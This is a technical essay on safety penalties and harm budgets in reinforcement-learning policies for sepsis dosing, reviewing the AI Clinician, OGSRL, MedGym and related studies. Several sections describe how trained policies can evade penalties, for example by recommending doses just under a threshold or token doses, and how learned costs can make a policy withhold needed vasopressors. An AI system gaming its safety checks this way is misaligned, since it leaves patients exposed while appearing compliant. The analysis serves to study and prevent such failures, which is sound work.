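In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues set out to make the AI Clinician safer. Jia had noticed that the original system had no hard-coded rule to prevent obviously dangerous decisions, according to *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post about the project. The clinicians on the team therefore defined four scenarios that they considered clearly unsafe.

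Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Low CVP suggests the patient needs fluid, although Festor and colleagues acknowledge that it is a poor guide.

| | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Steps with this condition | Doctors' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL/h of fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
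| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or lower, CVP 5 or lower | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | MAP 75 or higher, CVP 15 or higher, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL/h of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Doctors are unlikely to have mistreated more than half of the patients with very low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues trained a separate model to identify which patients received the "unsafe" decisions. In scenario A, these patients tended to have low SOFA scores and low lactate, so their doctors may have tolerated low pressure because they were otherwise fairly well. Some patients may also have been receiving end-of-life care, despite the team's attempt to exclude them.

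The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a doctor's recorded decision matched one of the scenarios, and retrained the policy. They chose 30 by trial and error and described it as "necessary and sufficient to alter the AI policy".

| | Unsafe decisions out of 984,269 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.9% |

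Festor and colleagues report that the retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors, but more than half of that difference existed before retraining. Retraining removed 1,150 unsafe decisions, about 6% of the original policy's total. At the remaining rate, three patients with full 72-hour records would receive about one unsafe recommendation between them. These counts come from the data the team used to train the policy, so they don't show how well the penalty would work for new patients.

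Scenario A accounts for about 70% of the doctors' unsafe decisions and the two overdosing scenarios for about 29%, so the total could fall even if one hazard became more common. The doctors' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Some decisions may fit two scenarios, or one of the figures may be a misprint.

### What a 30-point penalty permits

A penalty lowers the reward for some doses but leaves every dose available to the policy, although the York post describes the penalties as a way of limiting the policy's ability to make dangerous decisions. A designer can calculate how much apparent benefit would outweigh a penalty.

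The original AI Clinician received +100 for survival and −100 for death. The retrained version appears to use the same scale, since its estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original. The difference between survival and death is therefore 200 points. If an unsafe dose appears to raise the chance of survival by g, it adds 200g to the expected reward, and the policy will choose it when:

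200g > 30, or g > 0.15

The break-even point is thus a gain of 15 percentage points in estimated survival. Discounting raises it because the survival reward comes later than the penalty. At the first of 18 steps, the final reward keeps 84% of its value, so the break-even point rises to about 18 percentage points.

The same penalty has a very different effect when the final rewards are smaller. The table ignores discounting.

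| Penalty | Break-even gain with ±100 for survival and death | Break-even gain with ±15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 percentage points | 17 percentage points |
| 30 | 15 percentage points | 100 percentage points |
| 100 | 50 percentage points | No possible gain is enough |

Some published penalties are tiny by this measure. The ventilation study *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024) subtracts 1 or 2 points for some unfavourable results during treatment and 300 points for a death within 72 hours (appendix, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*). A fall of 0.7 percentage points in the risk of early death would therefore outweigh a 2-point penalty.

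A single dose is unlikely to raise survival by 15 percentage points, so a policy with accurate estimates would rarely recommend a dose that carries the 30-point penalty. But estimates are least reliable for doses that doctors seldom gave, and the policy chooses whichever dose has the highest estimate. It has therefore probably overestimated the benefits of many of the unsafe doses it still recommends.

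A penalty can also rule out a dose that would help. If the dose really raises survival by 10 percentage points, a 30-point penalty makes the policy reject it, so ten more of every 100 such patients die. Festor and colleagues give the example of patients with bleeding around the brain, whose doctors may raise their blood pressure well above normal. Under Scenario B, a high vasopressor dose would count as unsafe for them.

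How the AI Clinician groups patients may explain why the penalty had so little effect. The original policy sorted patients' records into 750 groups and gave one recommendation for each. Suppose the retrained policy did the same, and one group contains 100 steps at which doctors gave no treatment, 20 of them with MAP below 55. The average penalty for "no treatment" in that group is then 6 points instead of 30, and the break-even gain is only 3 percentage points. If the policy still recommends no treatment, that applies to all 100 steps, including the 20 unsafe ones. A larger penalty could change the recommendation, but the change would also apply to the other 80 steps.

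### Retraining against sudden dose changes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), a conference paper that preceded Jia and colleagues' safety analysis, details how they retrained their policy to make fewer sudden dose changes.

They made two changes. First, they added the change from the previous vasopressor dose to the patient's state. Second, they added a penalty to the training cost function, or loss. The new loss is the average over the training records of:

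(target − Q)² + λ₁ · max(|Q| − 20, 0) + λ₂ · max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

- The first term is the usual training error. It compares the network's value for the recorded dose, Q, with a target based on the reward and the next state.
- The second comes from the 2017 design and discourages values outside the range −20 to +20.
- The third is the new penalty. V is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous dose, in µg/kg/min. The term is zero for changes up to 0.75 and then increases with the excess.

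The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two penalties.

| | Patients with a jump above 0.75 | Time on vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 3% | 15% |
| Original policy | 35% | 38% |
| Modified policy | 8% | 24% |

This is a much larger improvement than Festor and colleagues achieved, and Jia and colleagues measured it on 2,160 patients whose records they had not used for training. However, the new penalty may not have caused the improvement.

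A neural network learns by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The new penalty uses the recommended dose, which is the dose with the highest value, and adjusting the weights slightly almost never changes which dose that is.

Suppose a patient is receiving no vasopressor. The network assigns a value of 6.0 to staying at zero and 6.4 to jumping to 0.786 µg/kg/min. It recommends the jump, so the penalty is λ₂ × 0.036. If a small change to the network's weights lowers the value of the jump to 6.39, the network still recommends it and the penalty stays the same. The penalty as printed therefore has zero gradient, however large λ₂ is, so it adds to the loss but gives the training program no direction in which to reduce it.

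The program may have worked differently from the printed formula. Both papers describe the term as penalising the network's values when the network recommends a jump, and a term that acted directly on those values could influence training. A designer could also average the penalties for all possible doses, giving more weight to doses with higher values. With the usual exponential weighting, and only the two doses in the example, the jump has a weight of 0.60 and the average penalty is 0.60 × λ₂ × 0.036. Lowering the jump's value from 6.4 to 6.3 reduces its weight to 0.57, so the average penalty falls slightly and gradient descent can keep reducing it.

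The improvement could also have come from the new state feature, which indicates whether the patient's dose has been rising or falling. This could help the network distinguish a patient in deepening shock from one who is coming off the drug. But the papers report only the combined effect of the two changes. Separating their effects would require training one policy with only the feature and another with only the penalty, and repeating each training run several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

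The modified policy also recommended vasopressors much less often, 24% of the time instead of 38%. This might explain some of the reduction in jumps, since a policy that recommends these drugs less often has fewer chances to start them suddenly at a high dose.

### Doses that escape the penalty

The policy could avoid the penalty by recommending 0.04 µg/kg/min at one step and 0.786 µg/kg/min at the next, because the change of 0.746 is below the 0.75 threshold.

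These two doses are the medians of their bands, so the actual jump between bands can be larger. The lower band covers doses from 0.002 to 0.079 µg/kg/min and the higher covers 0.45 to 1.005, so a dose could change by as much as 1.003 µg/kg/min.

Jia and colleagues used the same threshold to measure the improvement. Their 2021 summary groups all changes up to 0.75 under the heading "Small-Medium Dose Change", so a policy that replaced jumps of 0.786 with jumps of 0.746 would appear much safer. Their chart of the largest change for each patient suggests that the modified policy was smoother overall, but a count of changes above 0.5 would still be a useful check.

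Festor and colleagues' scenarios have similar gaps. Scenario A applies only if the patient receives no vasopressor, so even the smallest dose avoids the penalty. After retraining, the policy recommended more low-dose vasopressors, which they interpret as a possible attempt to treat previously untreated low blood pressure. That may be right, but optimizing only to avoid the penalty would produce the same change. A patient with a MAP of 48 mm Hg who receives 0.02 µg/kg/min is no longer in scenario A, although the dose may be far too small.

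A graded penalty, such as one proportional to the square of the dose change, avoids these abrupt boundaries. With this squared term, a jump of 0.746 would receive 90% of the penalty for a jump of 0.786. Squaring also favours gradual changes, because two steps of 0.393 incur half the penalty of one step of 0.786, and four equal steps incur a quarter. A penalty proportional to the change itself would give the same total however the policy divided the increase.

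But a squared penalty also applies to changes the patient needs, so the policy could respond too slowly to a sudden collapse. The designer could exempt small changes or lower the penalty's weight when MAP is very low, though each exception creates another threshold.

A designer can penalise the patient's condition as well as the dose. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* includes a safety cost that covers lactate above 4.0 mmol/L, oxygen saturation below 88% and high vasopressor doses. The cost is averaged over time, so it can include dangerous periods between treatment decisions. Such a cost would help to detect a token dose that left a patient's lactate high, but it would also penalise a policy for deterioration that no treatment could have prevented.

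### Evidence from later studies

Later researchers have also found sudden dose changes in other policies. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, tested a policy trained with a different algorithm, DDPG, which chooses from a continuous range of doses. The policy recommended changes above 0.75 µg/kg/min in 21% of cases, compared with 2.45% for doctors. These percentages appear to count doses rather than patients, so they cannot be directly compared with Jia and colleagues' results. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated treatment task built from patient records, lists sudden dose changes among the limitations of policies that consider only the patient's current state.

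Fang and colleagues also show that a safety cost can be too restrictive. They trained another policy with a hand-written cost, and it made no sudden changes because it never recommended a vasopressor. They used the cost to set a limit on total harm rather than as a simple penalty, but an excessive penalty could have the same effect.

Fang and colleagues then used a cost learned from doctors' decisions. The resulting policy also made no large jumps, and its highest vasopressor dose was 0.11 µg/kg/min. They consider this appropriate and not overly conservative. That is hard to accept for patients in severe shock, since by their figures doctors gave more than 0.75 µg/kg/min in 2.27% of cases. The reported maximum also conflicts with another of their results. On their measure of average distance from the doctors' vasopressor doses, this policy scores 1.13, while a policy that never gives any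 drug scores 0.32. A policy limited to 0.11 could not be that much further from the doctors' doses than one that gives nothing, unless the two results use different units or data.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* provides the most relevant later evidence on the AI Clinician. It used rules based on Festor and colleagues' work to look for extreme doses in 725 test cases from a newer database.

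| | Unsafe underdosing | Unsafe overdosing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| AI Clinician | 0.53% | 2.34% |
| SepsisAgent | 0.08% | 0.14% |

Here the AI Clinician made about five times as many unsafe decisions as the doctors, whereas in the 2022 study it made slightly fewer. This suggests that a policy found to be safer than doctors may not remain so when it is trained and tested on other data. It does not prove that the earlier counts were wrong, because the database, the test patients and possibly the exact rules were different. The researchers tested a version of the original AI Clinician without the 30-point penalty, so the effect of that penalty still needs independent replication.

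SepsisAgent is a language model that tries out possible doses on a learned patient simulator before choosing one. Its reward penalises breaking clinical guidelines, but most of its safety improvement came earlier in training. Training on examples of clinical reasoning and treatment decisions reduced its combined rate of unsafe decisions from 2.75% to 0.51%, and reinforcement learning with the penalised reward then reduced it to 0.22%. That last stage also included rewards for survival and improving health, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

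### Choosing the size of a penalty

To set the size of a penalty, a designer can start by asking clinicians how much a dose would have to improve survival before they would accept its risks. The designer can then multiply their answer by the difference between the rewards for survival and death. On the AI Clinician's scale, where that difference is 200, an answer of 10 percentage points gives a penalty of 20. This is a better starting point than trial and error, which can show when a penalty begins to change a policy but not whether the penalty is the right size.

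The right penalty may differ between hazards. Festor and colleagues used 30 points for all four scenarios, although clinicians might demand much stronger evidence for withholding all treatment from a patient in shock than for giving extra fluid to one with normal blood pressure. They note that designers could tune each penalty separately. If clinicians say that no survival benefit would justify a dose, the designer should block it rather than penalize it.

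The designer must also decide whether to apply the penalty once or at every step. Under Festor and colleagues' method, leaving a patient with very low blood pressure untreated for three steps subtracts 90 points, so the 12-hour plan would have to appear to raise survival by 45 percentage points to offset the penalty. Penalizing every step makes sense if harm increases with time. Each sudden change in dose is a separate event and should receive its own penalty.

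The calculation gives only a first estimate, because the grouping of patients and errors in training can change a penalty's effect. The team should retrain the policy with a range of penalties, for example 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80, and compare the results on patients whose records it has not used. Some algorithms adjust the penalty automatically during training, but someone still has to choose the target level of harm.

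For each penalty, the team should count both the error it is meant to reduce and the opposite error. If unsafe high doses become less common but more patients with low blood pressure go untreated, the policy has replaced one hazard with another. Fang and colleagues reported the maximum dose as well as the number of jumps, which allowed them to discover that their hand-written cost function had eliminated vasopressors.

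The team should also look at decisions just outside the penalised range. A cluster of recommendations at 0.746, or at the smallest possible vasopressor dose, would suggest that the policy has learned to avoid the penalty without reducing the danger. Using different safety measures for training and testing also helps. SepsisAgent, for example, was trained with guideline penalties and tested with separate rules for extreme doses.

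### When a penalty is useful

Penalties are easy to add to existing software because the designer only has to change the reward or the loss. They also always leave the policy with a dose to recommend, whereas strict rules may exclude every dose. Suppose one rule forbids more than 0.65 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine when MAP is above 95, and another forbids changing the dose by more than 0.10 in a single step. If a patient receiving 0.80 reaches a MAP of 100, the first rule requires a dose of 0.65 or less and the second requires at least 0.70, so no dose satisfies both. Penalties let the policy trade off the risk of keeping the dose too high against the risk of reducing it too quickly.

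This flexibility is useful when doctors would also weigh one risk against another. It is a poor fit for a dose that doctors would never knowingly give, because a large enough error in the policy's survival estimate can still make that dose appear worthwhile. A designer could make the penalty larger than the entire difference between survival and death, which is 200 points for the AI Clinician, so that in principle no survival benefit could outweigh it. But a neural network only approximates the value of each dose, and a very large penalty may cause it to undervalue similar doses that are safe. If the designer penalises only decisions that doctors actually made, as Festor and colleagues did, the network may also learn little about an unsafe dose that is absent from the records.

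## Limiting expected harm across a course of treatment

A limit on expected harm lets the designer state how much harm is acceptable on average, and the training program then computes the penalty for each hazardous event needed to meet that limit. If the designer fixes the penalty instead, they discover only after training how many hazardous events the policy causes.

### The constrained problem

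The mathematical form is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds the expected-cost limit to the ordinary version. With c for the safety cost of each step and d for the budget, training looks for the policy π that solves:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …]

J(π) is the expected discounted reward, as before. A designer can set several costs, each with its own budget. For example, *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sets limits for oxygen saturation below 92% and for urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

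Clinicians can interpret the budget only if the cost has a unit they recognise. If c is 1 when a patient first suffers a serious injury and 0 otherwise, C(π) is the proportion of patients seriously injured. If c is 1 for every four-hour step at a very high dose, C(π) is the average number of such steps per patient.

Many algorithms discount the cost as well as the reward, as does Yan and colleagues' formulation. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury at the last of 18 steps counts 0.84 times as much as one at the first. If all the injuries under a policy came at the last step, about 2.4% of patients could be injured and the policy would still meet a 2% budget.

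### Raising the penalty until the policy meets the budget

The usual way to solve the problem is to combine the reward and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. When the policy exceeds its budget, λ rises, and when it is under budget, λ falls, but never below zero.

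Suppose the harm is a serious loss of blood supply to the fingers, toes or bowel, which high vasopressor doses can cause, and a policy may cause it in at most 2% of patients. For simplicity, suppose there are only three policies, whose rewards are measured on the AI Clinician's scale from −100 to +100.

| Policy | Expected reward | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-dose | 60 | 5% |
| Moderate | 58 | 2% |
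| Low-dose | 50 | 1% |

Let λ start at 0 and η be 1,000. The middle columns below show each policy's reward minus λ times its injury rate. They leave out λd, which is the same for all three.

| Round | λ | High-dose | Moderate | Low-dose | Best policy | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 50.0 | High-dose | +30 |
| 2 | 30 | 58.5 | 57.4 | 49.7 | High-dose | +30 |
| 3 | 60 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 49.4 | High-dose | +30 |
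| 4 | 90 | 55.5 | 56.2 | 49.1 | Moderate | 0 |

After three updates, the moderate policy scores highest and λ stops changing. A designer who had fixed the penalty at 30 would have kept the high-dose policy and its 5% injury rate. λ also adapts to the scale of the reward, so it would rise further if every reward doubled.

Training doesn't always settle on one policy. If the moderate policy injured 1.5% of patients, λ would fall by 5 in each round that used it, until the high-dose policy scored higher again and its use raised λ by 30. The program would use the high-dose policy in one round out of seven, for an average injury rate of exactly 2%. A random mixture like this is often the best solution mathematically, because it uses the whole budget. In a hospital, it would mean choosing one patient in seven at random for a plan with more than three times the risk of injury. The designer can instead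 use the moderate policy alone and leave part of the budget unused.

The multiplier is used only during training. The finished policy doesn't count injuries or become more cautious when there are too many, so the hospital has to monitor them.

### What an average permits

A 2% injury budget allows 20 injuries among 1,000 patients. All 20 could occur in one group of 50, such as patients with severe arterial disease. That group's risk would then be 40%, while the other 950 patients would have none. Training might favour this result if protecting the 50 would lower the reward for everyone else.

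The designer can set a separate limit on expected harm for a group of patients, but must identify the group in advance and have enough data on it. If one patient in a group of 50 is injured, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 11%.

Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. In *MedGym*, a benchmark for testing treatment policies on simulated patients, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) used the Lagrangian method to train policies for acute low blood pressure. The target mean arterial pressure (MAP) was 65 to 80 mm Hg. Under one policy trained for the whole population, the average MAP of ten test patients was 78, within the target. But on average, these patients spent only 53% of the time at 65 or above. Some had pressures far too high and others far too low.

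The safety cost in that experiment adds points for high blood pressure, raised lactate, low urine output and low blood oxygen, and its average must stay below 0.8. It omits low blood pressure because the reward is meant to handle it, so a policy can meet the safety limit while leaving patients' blood pressure too low. Adding the harms together also lets a policy trade one for another. A constant mean arterial pressure of 93 mm Hg reaches 0.8 on its own, and so does a constant lactate of 3.6 mmol/L, although clinicians might worry far more about one than the other.

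### Limits on probability and on the worst outcomes

A probability limit restricts how many patients may exceed a threshold. A tail limit restricts the average cost among the worst-affected patients, such as the worst 5%. This average is called the conditional value at risk. In the table, three policies treat 100 patients each, and the cost is the number of four-hour steps at a very high vasopressor dose.

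| Patients who receive the very high dose | Average steps, all patients | Patients with more than 2 steps | Average steps, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patients, 1 step each | 0.5 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 patients, 5 steps each | 0.5 | 10% | 5 |
| 5 patients, 10 steps each | 0.5 | 5% | 10 |

All three policies meet an expected-cost limit of 0.5. The policy in the second row violates a rule that at most 5% of patients may have more than two steps. The policy in the third row meets that rule, although five patients spend 40 hours each at the very high dose under it. Only the policy in the first row meets a tail limit of 4 steps.

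The 50 high-risk patients still need their own harm limit under either alternative, because neither prevents harm from being concentrated among them. When harm is measured only by whether an injury happens, its average equals its probability, so a 2% limit on that probability allows the same concentration. The tail limit depends on how badly the worst-affected patients do, whether or not anyone could have predicted who they would be.

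Tail limits also need more data. Jia and colleagues' test set had 2,160 patients, so the worst 1% would be about 22 people, and a few faulty records could change their average substantially.

### Estimating harm from past records

So far, the examples have assumed that the injury rates are known. Offline, the program has to estimate them, which is hardest for rarely used doses. If three patients received a dose and none was injured, the estimated risk is zero, but the true risk could be as high as 63% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). It takes about 150 patients without an injury to show with the same confidence that the risk is below 2%.

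Optimisation makes this worse, because it favours doses whose harm the program underestimates. For example, Yan and colleagues trained a policy with limits on oxygen saturation and urine output inside a model learned from patient records. The limits reduced the number of unsafe states in the model's predictions, but the policy had found doses that were safe only in those predictions. Its choices almost never matched the doctors', and its fluid doses scored about 76 times as high as theirs on a measure of abrupt change.

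An earlier approach was to change treatment only when the data clearly support the change. Seldonian algorithms let the user define unacceptable behaviour and a tolerated probability of error, and keep the existing policy if the evidence for a new one is too weak. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, requiring a high probability that the new policy is no worse than the doctors' on any of several objectives.

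### Keeping the policy within the evidence

Yan and colleagues' method, OGSRL (Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning), treats a lack of evidence as another cost with its own budget. It works in four steps:

1. Learn a model of how patients respond to treatment from past records.
2. Train a classifier, called the guardian, to recognise combinations of patient state and dose that the records cover well.
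3. Assign a cost of 1 whenever the policy reaches a combination outside that region, and 0 otherwise.
4. Find the policy with the highest reward that meets both this budget and the clinical safety budgets.

The guardian checks states as well as doses because a series of common doses can lead to an uncommon condition. Suppose doctors often give a litre of fluid, but almost never six times in a row. By the sixth litre, the patient may be in a state for which the model has no comparable cases. A method that only discourages unusual doses might miss this because each dose is common by itself.

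In the theoretical analysis, the guardian is based on the smallest region of a certain mathematical shape that contains nearly all the recorded combinations. Yan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this region very probably lies within the area the records really cover, and that a policy meeting the guardian's budget very probably stays inside it for a set number of steps. If the designer also tightens the safety budgets to allow for estimation error, the policy should meet the original budgets and earn close to the best possible reward.

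The proofs don't give a usable safety margin for sepsis. They assume that similar patients respond similarly to similar doses, and the error depends on the distance within which two cases count as similar. With 13 patient features and two doses, halving that distance without increasing the sampling error requires about 270 million times as many records. The policy that Yan and colleagues tested also used simpler substitutes for the classifier and the patient model in the proofs.

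Some of the printed mathematics can't be right. The formula requires only 13 records for 95% confidence in the guardian's region, with a tolerance of one percentage point, but 13 points cannot enclose a region in 15 dimensions. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard one for such problems, would require about 15,000 records, so the formula may be a misprint. The definition of a safe policy uses the absolute distance from the budget, so a policy far over budget would qualify.

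Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays, using four-hour steps. The reward was 1 divided by the SOFA score. In the table, a higher change score means less steady vasopressor doses.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality | Vasopressor change score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | | 6.32% | 4.34 |
| Conservative Q-learning, which discourages unusual doses | 79% | 4.86% | 4.18 |
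| The same, with the guardian | 91% | 5.53% | 3.13 |
| Safety limits without the guardian | Almost 0% | Not available | 50.5 |
| Guardian without safety limits | 57% | 2.32% | 1.24 |
| Guardian and safety limits (OGSRL) | 55% | 1.38% | 4.34 |

The guardian clearly helps. With the same safety limits, adding it made a policy's wildly unsteady doses about as steady as the doctors'. It is harder to judge how much the safety limits contribute, because the guardian alone also reduced the number of unsafe states, and the two guarded policies' mortality estimates each varied by about half a percentage point between training runs.

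Estimated mortality is 78% lower under OGSRL than under the doctors' treatment. That is implausibly large for a change in fluid and vasopressor doses, and no patient was treated using the policy. The reported 51% gain in reward is also hard to interpret, because improvements in the mildest cases dominate the total. The reward is 1/SOFA, so lowering a score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5, while lowering it from 20 to 10 adds only 0.05.

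Like other cautious offline methods, the guardian doesn't correct for confounding. It counts any common dose as well supported, even if an unrecorded clinical sign has distorted the dose's estimated harm.

### Lactate as a safety cost

Much of the recent work on limits uses lactate as the safety cost. MedGym also studies what happens between decisions. A patient could look safe at 08:00 and at noon but have been in danger at 10:00, and a limit that applies only at decision times would miss this.

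*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that chooses both the doses and the time until the next decision, from half an hour to 36 hours. The number of decisions over 96 hours is limited. The policy must keep the probability that lactate ever exceeds 8.5 mmol/L during treatment below a chosen value, α.

To enforce this, the method checks at each decision whether the current lactate plus a safety margin is within the limit. The margin covers how far lactate might rise before the next check, so a longer wait needs a larger margin. At each decision, lactate plus the margin may exceed the limit, or lactate may later rise by more than the margin allows. These risks add up, so to keep the overall risk within α over K decisions, the method limits the probability of each failure to α/(2K). For an overall risk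 of 5% and eight decisions, that is about 0.3%.

The experiments simplified the theory by using a constant margin, because one that varied with the waiting time made training unstable. To keep lactate below 8.5, for example, training might aim for 3.5 or less. The researchers built the simulator from one patient's records, then tested each trained policy in 500 simulated courses of treatment with more random variation than in training. In the table, a course is "safe" if lactate stayed below 8.5 from hour 20 onwards.

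| Policy, with eight decisions in 96 hours | Safe courses | Average lactate (mmol/L) | Average SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit, flexible timing | 100% | 6.23 | 7.85 |
| Safety limit, fixed timing | 0.6% | 8.53 | 8.15 |
| No safety limit, flexible timing | 25.8% | 6.60 | 8.92 |
| No safety limit, fixed timing | 0% | 8.24 | 8.25 |

The second row shows that including a limit in training doesn't ensure that the policy meets it. But eight evenly spaced decisions are 12 hours apart, and no intensive-care unit would leave a vasopressor dose unreviewed for that long, so flexible timing may have done well largely because even spacing was such a poor alternative. In MedGym's sepsis tests, flexible timing made little difference to safety and sometimes reduced it slightly.

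Calling a policy "safe" also means little when the lactate limit is as high as 8.5. The policy with a perfect safety record had an average lactate above 6. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors consider anything above 2 abnormal, that mortality is significantly higher above 4, and that their choice of limit needs further scrutiny.

MedGym uses a stricter lactate limit of 4.0 mmol/L and many more patients. The team built 770 simulators, each from one patient's records, and held back 70 for testing. With fixed timing, lactate stayed below the limit 97% of the time under policies trained for the individual patient, 91% under policies trained for a cluster of similar patients, and 89% under policies trained for the whole population. The individual policies show what might be possible with perfect information, because their simulators used the patient's whole record, including the part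 a doctor would not yet have seen.

The population policy's average of 89% of the time below the limit is also misleading. The standard deviation between patients was 29 percentage points, close to the maximum of 31 possible for that average. A spread this wide arises only if most patients are below the limit almost all the time and a few almost never are. Seven or eight of the 70 patients probably spent nearly the whole 96 hours above it.

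MedGym also shows how learning from fixed records can weaken safety. In a test with ten patients, the policies that generated the records kept lactate below the limit 100% of the time. Individual policies trained on those records by a standard method kept it there only 84% of the time, while a cautious method with a guardian reached 99.9%. However, the records came from policies that were already safe, an advantage that hospital data lack.

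### Does lactate measure illness or unsafe treatment?

A high lactate may mean that a dose was harmful, that the infection is getting worse, or that a failing liver is clearing lactate slowly. A safety cost based on lactate counts all three equally, although the policy can influence only part of it. A doctor could meet a limit on this cost more easily by treating healthier patients.

In a simulator, the effect of treatment on lactate depends on the equations. Both studies start from the same one:

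rate of change of lactate = k₇ × vasopressor + k₈ × oxygen shortage − k₉ × excess lactate − k₁₀ × fluid

Because the constants k are all positive, more vasopressor always raises lactate in this equation, and more fluid always lowers it. In a real patient with very low blood pressure, a vasopressor may restore blood supply to the organs and lower lactate, while too much fluid can build up in the lungs.

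The sepsis simulators can't represent this benefit directly because their six patient measurements don't include blood pressure. Vasopressors appear in only one other equation, where they reduce urine output. The reward also penalises their use, through the SOFA score and a separate penalty. A neural network adds corrections to the equations and could learn some benefit from the data, but the built-in assumptions all favour less vasopressor. A policy that meets the lactate limit in these simulators may have learned only to avoid a drug they treat as harmful.

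A designer could instead apply the budget to something the policy controls more directly, such as hours at a very high dose, and keep lactate as a measure of how patients respond. OGSRL has a similar problem with oxygen saturation, because its policy sets fluid and vasopressor doses but not the ventilator.

### Patients who start above the limit

If a patient arrives with a lactate of 10 mmol/L, no policy can satisfy a rule that lactate must never exceed 8.5, so the rule cannot guide her treatment. Wang and colleagues measured safety only from hour 20, which allows time for recovery but ignores harm in the first 20 hours. They also state that their policy is not intended for patients outside the normal operating range, who would need a separate emergency controller, so the guarantee excludes some of the patients at greatest risk.

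When the limit applies to the average across patients, very ill patients leave less of the budget for everyone else. Suppose 100 patients may spend an average of 10% of their time with lactate above 4 mmol/L, and eight will stay above that level throughout, whatever the treatment. Those eight use eight of the ten percentage points, so the other 92 may average only about 2% of their time above 4 mmol/L, and the policy could treat them too cautiously. If 12 patients stayed above that level throughout, no policy could meet the budget, and the multiplier would keep rising until avoiding high lactate outweighed survival.

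The designer could set a limit relative to the patient's starting point, for example that lactate must not rise more than 1 mmol/L above its level on arrival, or that it must fall by a certain proportion within six hours. Clinicians would have to choose the numbers, and some patients will miss even these targets despite good care. A separate budget for patients who start above the limit would at least prevent their results from changing how the policy treats others.

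### Learning limits from doctors' decisions

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning estimates the safety cost from doctors' decisions. It first trains a policy to maximise a known reward, then compares the policy's decisions with the doctors'. If the policy often chooses a high-reward dose that doctors avoid, the algorithm raises the cost of that dose, on the assumption that doctors avoid it for safety reasons. It then retrains the policy with the new cost and repeats the process until the policy's decisions are similar to the doctors'.

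Fang and colleagues, whose sepsis policies appeared in the discussion of penalties, used this approach because safety costs are difficult to write by hand. Their cost function accounts for the patient's earlier treatment, so it can distinguish a high dose reached gradually from a sudden one. Hospital records contain few clearly unsafe courses of treatment, so they generated examples with a learned patient model. The inferred limits therefore depend partly on that model's estimates.

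The method can wrongly infer a safety rule from a hospital's habits. Suppose a hospital starts norepinephrine only after a specialist places a central line, which usually takes two hours. The records contain almost no early doses, so the program may classify them as dangerous, although the Surviving Sepsis Campaign allows immediate vasopressors in some cases. A shortage of pumps or a local preference for fluids could have the same effect.

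A learned cost can also rule out treatment that is rare but necessary, which may explain why Fang and colleagues' learned cost produced a policy with such a low maximum vasopressor dose. It also makes common mistakes look safe. In the records that Festor and colleagues examined, doctors gave little or no treatment in more than half of the steps with very low blood pressure. A program that learned from those records would probably assign little cost to doing the same, whatever the doctors' reasons.

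The inferred cost also depends on the reward. If the reward omits kidney damage, doctors' efforts to protect the kidneys will appear as unexplained limits on certain doses. These limits may be useful, but they would be wrong for a patient whose kidneys have failed permanently.

It is therefore better to have clinicians review inferred limits than to treat them as finished rules. The team could list the doses and patient states with the highest learned costs and ask doctors from several hospitals why they avoid them. It could then keep the limits that have a clinical reason and drop those that only reflect one hospital's practice.

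### Setting and justifying a budget

To set a harm budget, a team can start from the rate of harm under current care. If 20 of every 1,000 similar patients now suffer a serious loss of blood supply, a 2% budget means the policy should not make this injury more common. The team would need a reason to allow more, such as a large gain in survival. It should also check whether current care is acceptable.

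It should then work out how much the budget reduces survival. In the three-policy example, the rewards for survival and death differ by 200 points, so each point of expected reward represents 0.5 percentage points of survival.

| Injury budget | Policy | Injuries per 1,000 patients | Extra deaths per 1,000, compared with the high-dose policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | High-dose | 50 | 0 |
| 2% | Moderate | 20 | 10 |
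| 1% | Low-dose | 10 | 50 |

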